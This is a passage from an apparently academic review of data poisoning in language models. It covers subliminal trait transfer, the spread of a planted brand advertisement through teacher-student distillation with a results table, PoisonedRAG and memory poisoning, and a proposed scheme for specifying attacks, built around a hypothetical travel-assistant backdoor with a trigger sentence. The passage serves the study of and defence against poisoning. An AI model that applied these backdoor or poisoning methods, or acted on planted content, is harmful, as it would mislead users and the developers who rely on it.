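None of the five technique groups fits this case, because no label is wrong, no content is false, and nobody planted a trigger or removed any data. A developer may do better to examine the trained model than the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the student's LoRA weights, without using the training data. Checking for one suspected trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences in a Qwen model and found that a student often also picks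 up preferences related to the teacher's.

In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote continuations of ordinary passages, and the biased teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next word. The label at every position was therefore a whole probability distribution, and the poison was in these labels rather than in the text. The researchers screened the passages and continuations for references to the animal, but the preference still transferred. Removing the names of ten animals from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer but did not end it when teacher and student were the same model.

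### When a model learns from a poisoned model

Distillation trains one model on the output of another, called the teacher, and companies use it to make small, cheap models. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only add examples to the teacher's fine-tuning data. The examples were otherwise useful answers that advertised an invented brand, "Gibble", and contained no trigger phrase.

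The teacher, Gemma2-9B, trained on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. It then answered 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks, and the student, Gemma2-2B, trained on those answers. In the untargeted attack, 50 poisoned examples covered a mixture of the student's tasks. In the targeted attack, all 25 poisoned examples came from one of those tasks, summarising reviews. The table gives the share of answers that advertised Gibble, averaged over three runs, with the reported spread.

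| Attack and test | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, tasks used for distillation | 69.2% (± 5.2) | 73.6% (± 4.0) |
| Untargeted, tasks new to both models | 5.6% (± 2.8) | 33.4% (± 6.1) |
| Targeted, chosen task | 69.4% (± 9.8) | 76.9% (± 7.2) |
| Targeted, other tasks | 0% | 0% |

Clean teachers and students never mentioned the brand. Chaudhari and colleagues emphasise that the student amplifies the teacher's bias. The evidence for this comes from the new tasks, where the rate rose sixfold. On the chosen task, the increase of 7.5 points is within the spread between runs. Their highest figure, a 29-fold increase, partly reflects a low starting point. A Qwen teacher in the same study advertised in only 1.6% of its answers to new tasks.

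Advertising probably spread to new tasks because the student's training data contained far more poison than the teacher's. The teacher's data contained 50 advertisements in 10,000 examples. If the teacher advertised as often in the 5,000 answers it produced for the student as it did in the test, about 3,460 of them contained advertisements, which made advertising a normal part of answering for the student. In the targeted attack, by the same calculation, the number of poisoned examples rose from 25 to about 350, all still in one task, which fits the absence of any spread.

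The poison count therefore depends on whose dataset one counts. The attacker wrote 25 or 50 examples, and the poisoned teacher generated the rest when an honest developer ran it, so the teacher serves as L in the second stage. Unlike the lists of numbers, these answers visibly contain the brand name, and a developer who knew what to look for could delete them.

Chaudhari and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker does not know either model's design, but the attacker can draw sample prompts from the tasks that the student's developer will later use. Someone poisoning a dataset today would seldom know what another company will distil from the resulting model. The experiment also doesn't show that a backdoor like the travel assistant's would pass through distillation. If the distillation prompts did not include the umbrella sentence, the teacher would hardly ever recommend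 the Hotel Quillmere, and the student would have few examples of the backdoor behaviour to learn from.

### Poisoned documents, memories and prompts

Some attacks are called poisoning although the model never trains on the poisoned text. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes PoisonedRAG, which plants text in such a collection. The planted text has to resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it, and it has to lead the model to the attacker's answer, for example that Bill Gates runs Apple.

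Attackers can similarly target an agent's long-term memory, where it stores information from earlier tasks. They can also target in-context examples, the sample questions and answers that a developer puts in a prompt to show the model what to do.

Xu and Parhi discuss PoisonedRAG among training-phase attacks that modify the training dataset, although it changes a collection that the model reads after training. They also place BadChain, which plants false reasoning in the prompt, in the training phase, while Zhou and colleagues class it as an inference-time attack. Vassilev and colleagues treat tampering with retrieved material as indirect prompt injection. That name is also imperfect, because the planted text can be a false statement, such as one about Apple's chief executive, that contains no instruction.

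There are good reasons to count attacks on retrieval collections, in-context examples and agent memory as poisoning. The attacker corrupts stored data that somebody else trusts, then leaves, and the damage reaches users who did nothing unusual. A false sentence on a public web page could enter both a pretraining dataset and a retrieval collection, and checking where text came from would help protect both. In-context examples are pairs (x, y), so the notation carries over, and an attacker can apply T to the questions and L to the answers. An agent that consults its memory before every task has, in effect, learned from experience, whether or not its weights have changed.

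The argument against is that the victim needs a different remedy. If a retrieved document makes the travel assistant recommend the Quillmere, the company can find the poisoned document in the record of the prompt and delete it, and the next answer will be free of it. If the poison was in the training data, deleting it does not change the existing model, so the company has to retrain the model or repair its weights. Detectors that inspect weights would also find nothing in a retrieval attack, and findings about how many poisoned examples a model must train on would not apply.

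The second argument is stronger for anyone who has to respond to an attack, because calling both problems "data poisoning" could lead a team to retrain a model that was never damaged. The names "retrieval poisoning" and "memory poisoning" are clear enough, as long as nobody counts them as data poisoning. This matches the scope of the review by Fendley and colleagues. But retrieval poisoning can become data poisoning. If the company later fine-tunes its assistant on saved conversations, answers based on the planted document become training data, and deleting the document no longer solves the problem.

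### What the four specifications need

The difficult cases support the design of the scheme. It specifies the change to the input separately from the change to the answer, so the same notation covers a rare word, a flipped ranking and a poem with a bird in it. None of the other classifications describes an attack precisely enough to test, but they were made for other purposes. A developer choosing where to put checks, for example, may reasonably prefer a list of stages.

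However, the scheme has serious omissions. It does not record the stage of training, so a planted web page and a planted fine-tuning example can have identical descriptions. It does not record who supplies the trigger, which determines whether restricting access to the system would help. It also omits the attacker's budget. Fendley and colleagues treat the amount of poison only as part of a metric, efficiency, but the amount an attacker can place is a condition of the attack, set before the result is measured. Sun and colleagues treat it as a condition by fixing a budget of ten examples in advance.

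These gaps can be filled without a fifth specification.

| Specification | What to add | The travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Poison set | Separate rules for training and test inputs; the budget, and whose dataset it refers to | Travel questions in both; 200 of the company's 100,000 examples |
| Trigger function | Separate versions for training and test; who supplies the trigger; where the altered answers come from | The umbrella sentence in both; the attacker or, by chance, a customer; answers edited by the attacker |
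| Poison behaviour | Which related behaviours count as success and which as spillover | Recommending the Quillmere counts; inventing restaurants is spillover |
| Deployment | The stage of training; what the attacker knows | Supervised fine-tuning; the attacker knows the task but not the model |

The identity trigger then belongs only under the trigger function, and deployment describes only the attacker's access and knowledge. For distillation, a researcher would fill in the table once for the teacher and once for the student. For subliminal learning, the entry for the source of the altered answers would provide most of the information, because nothing else in the description distinguishes the poisoned lists from harmless ones.
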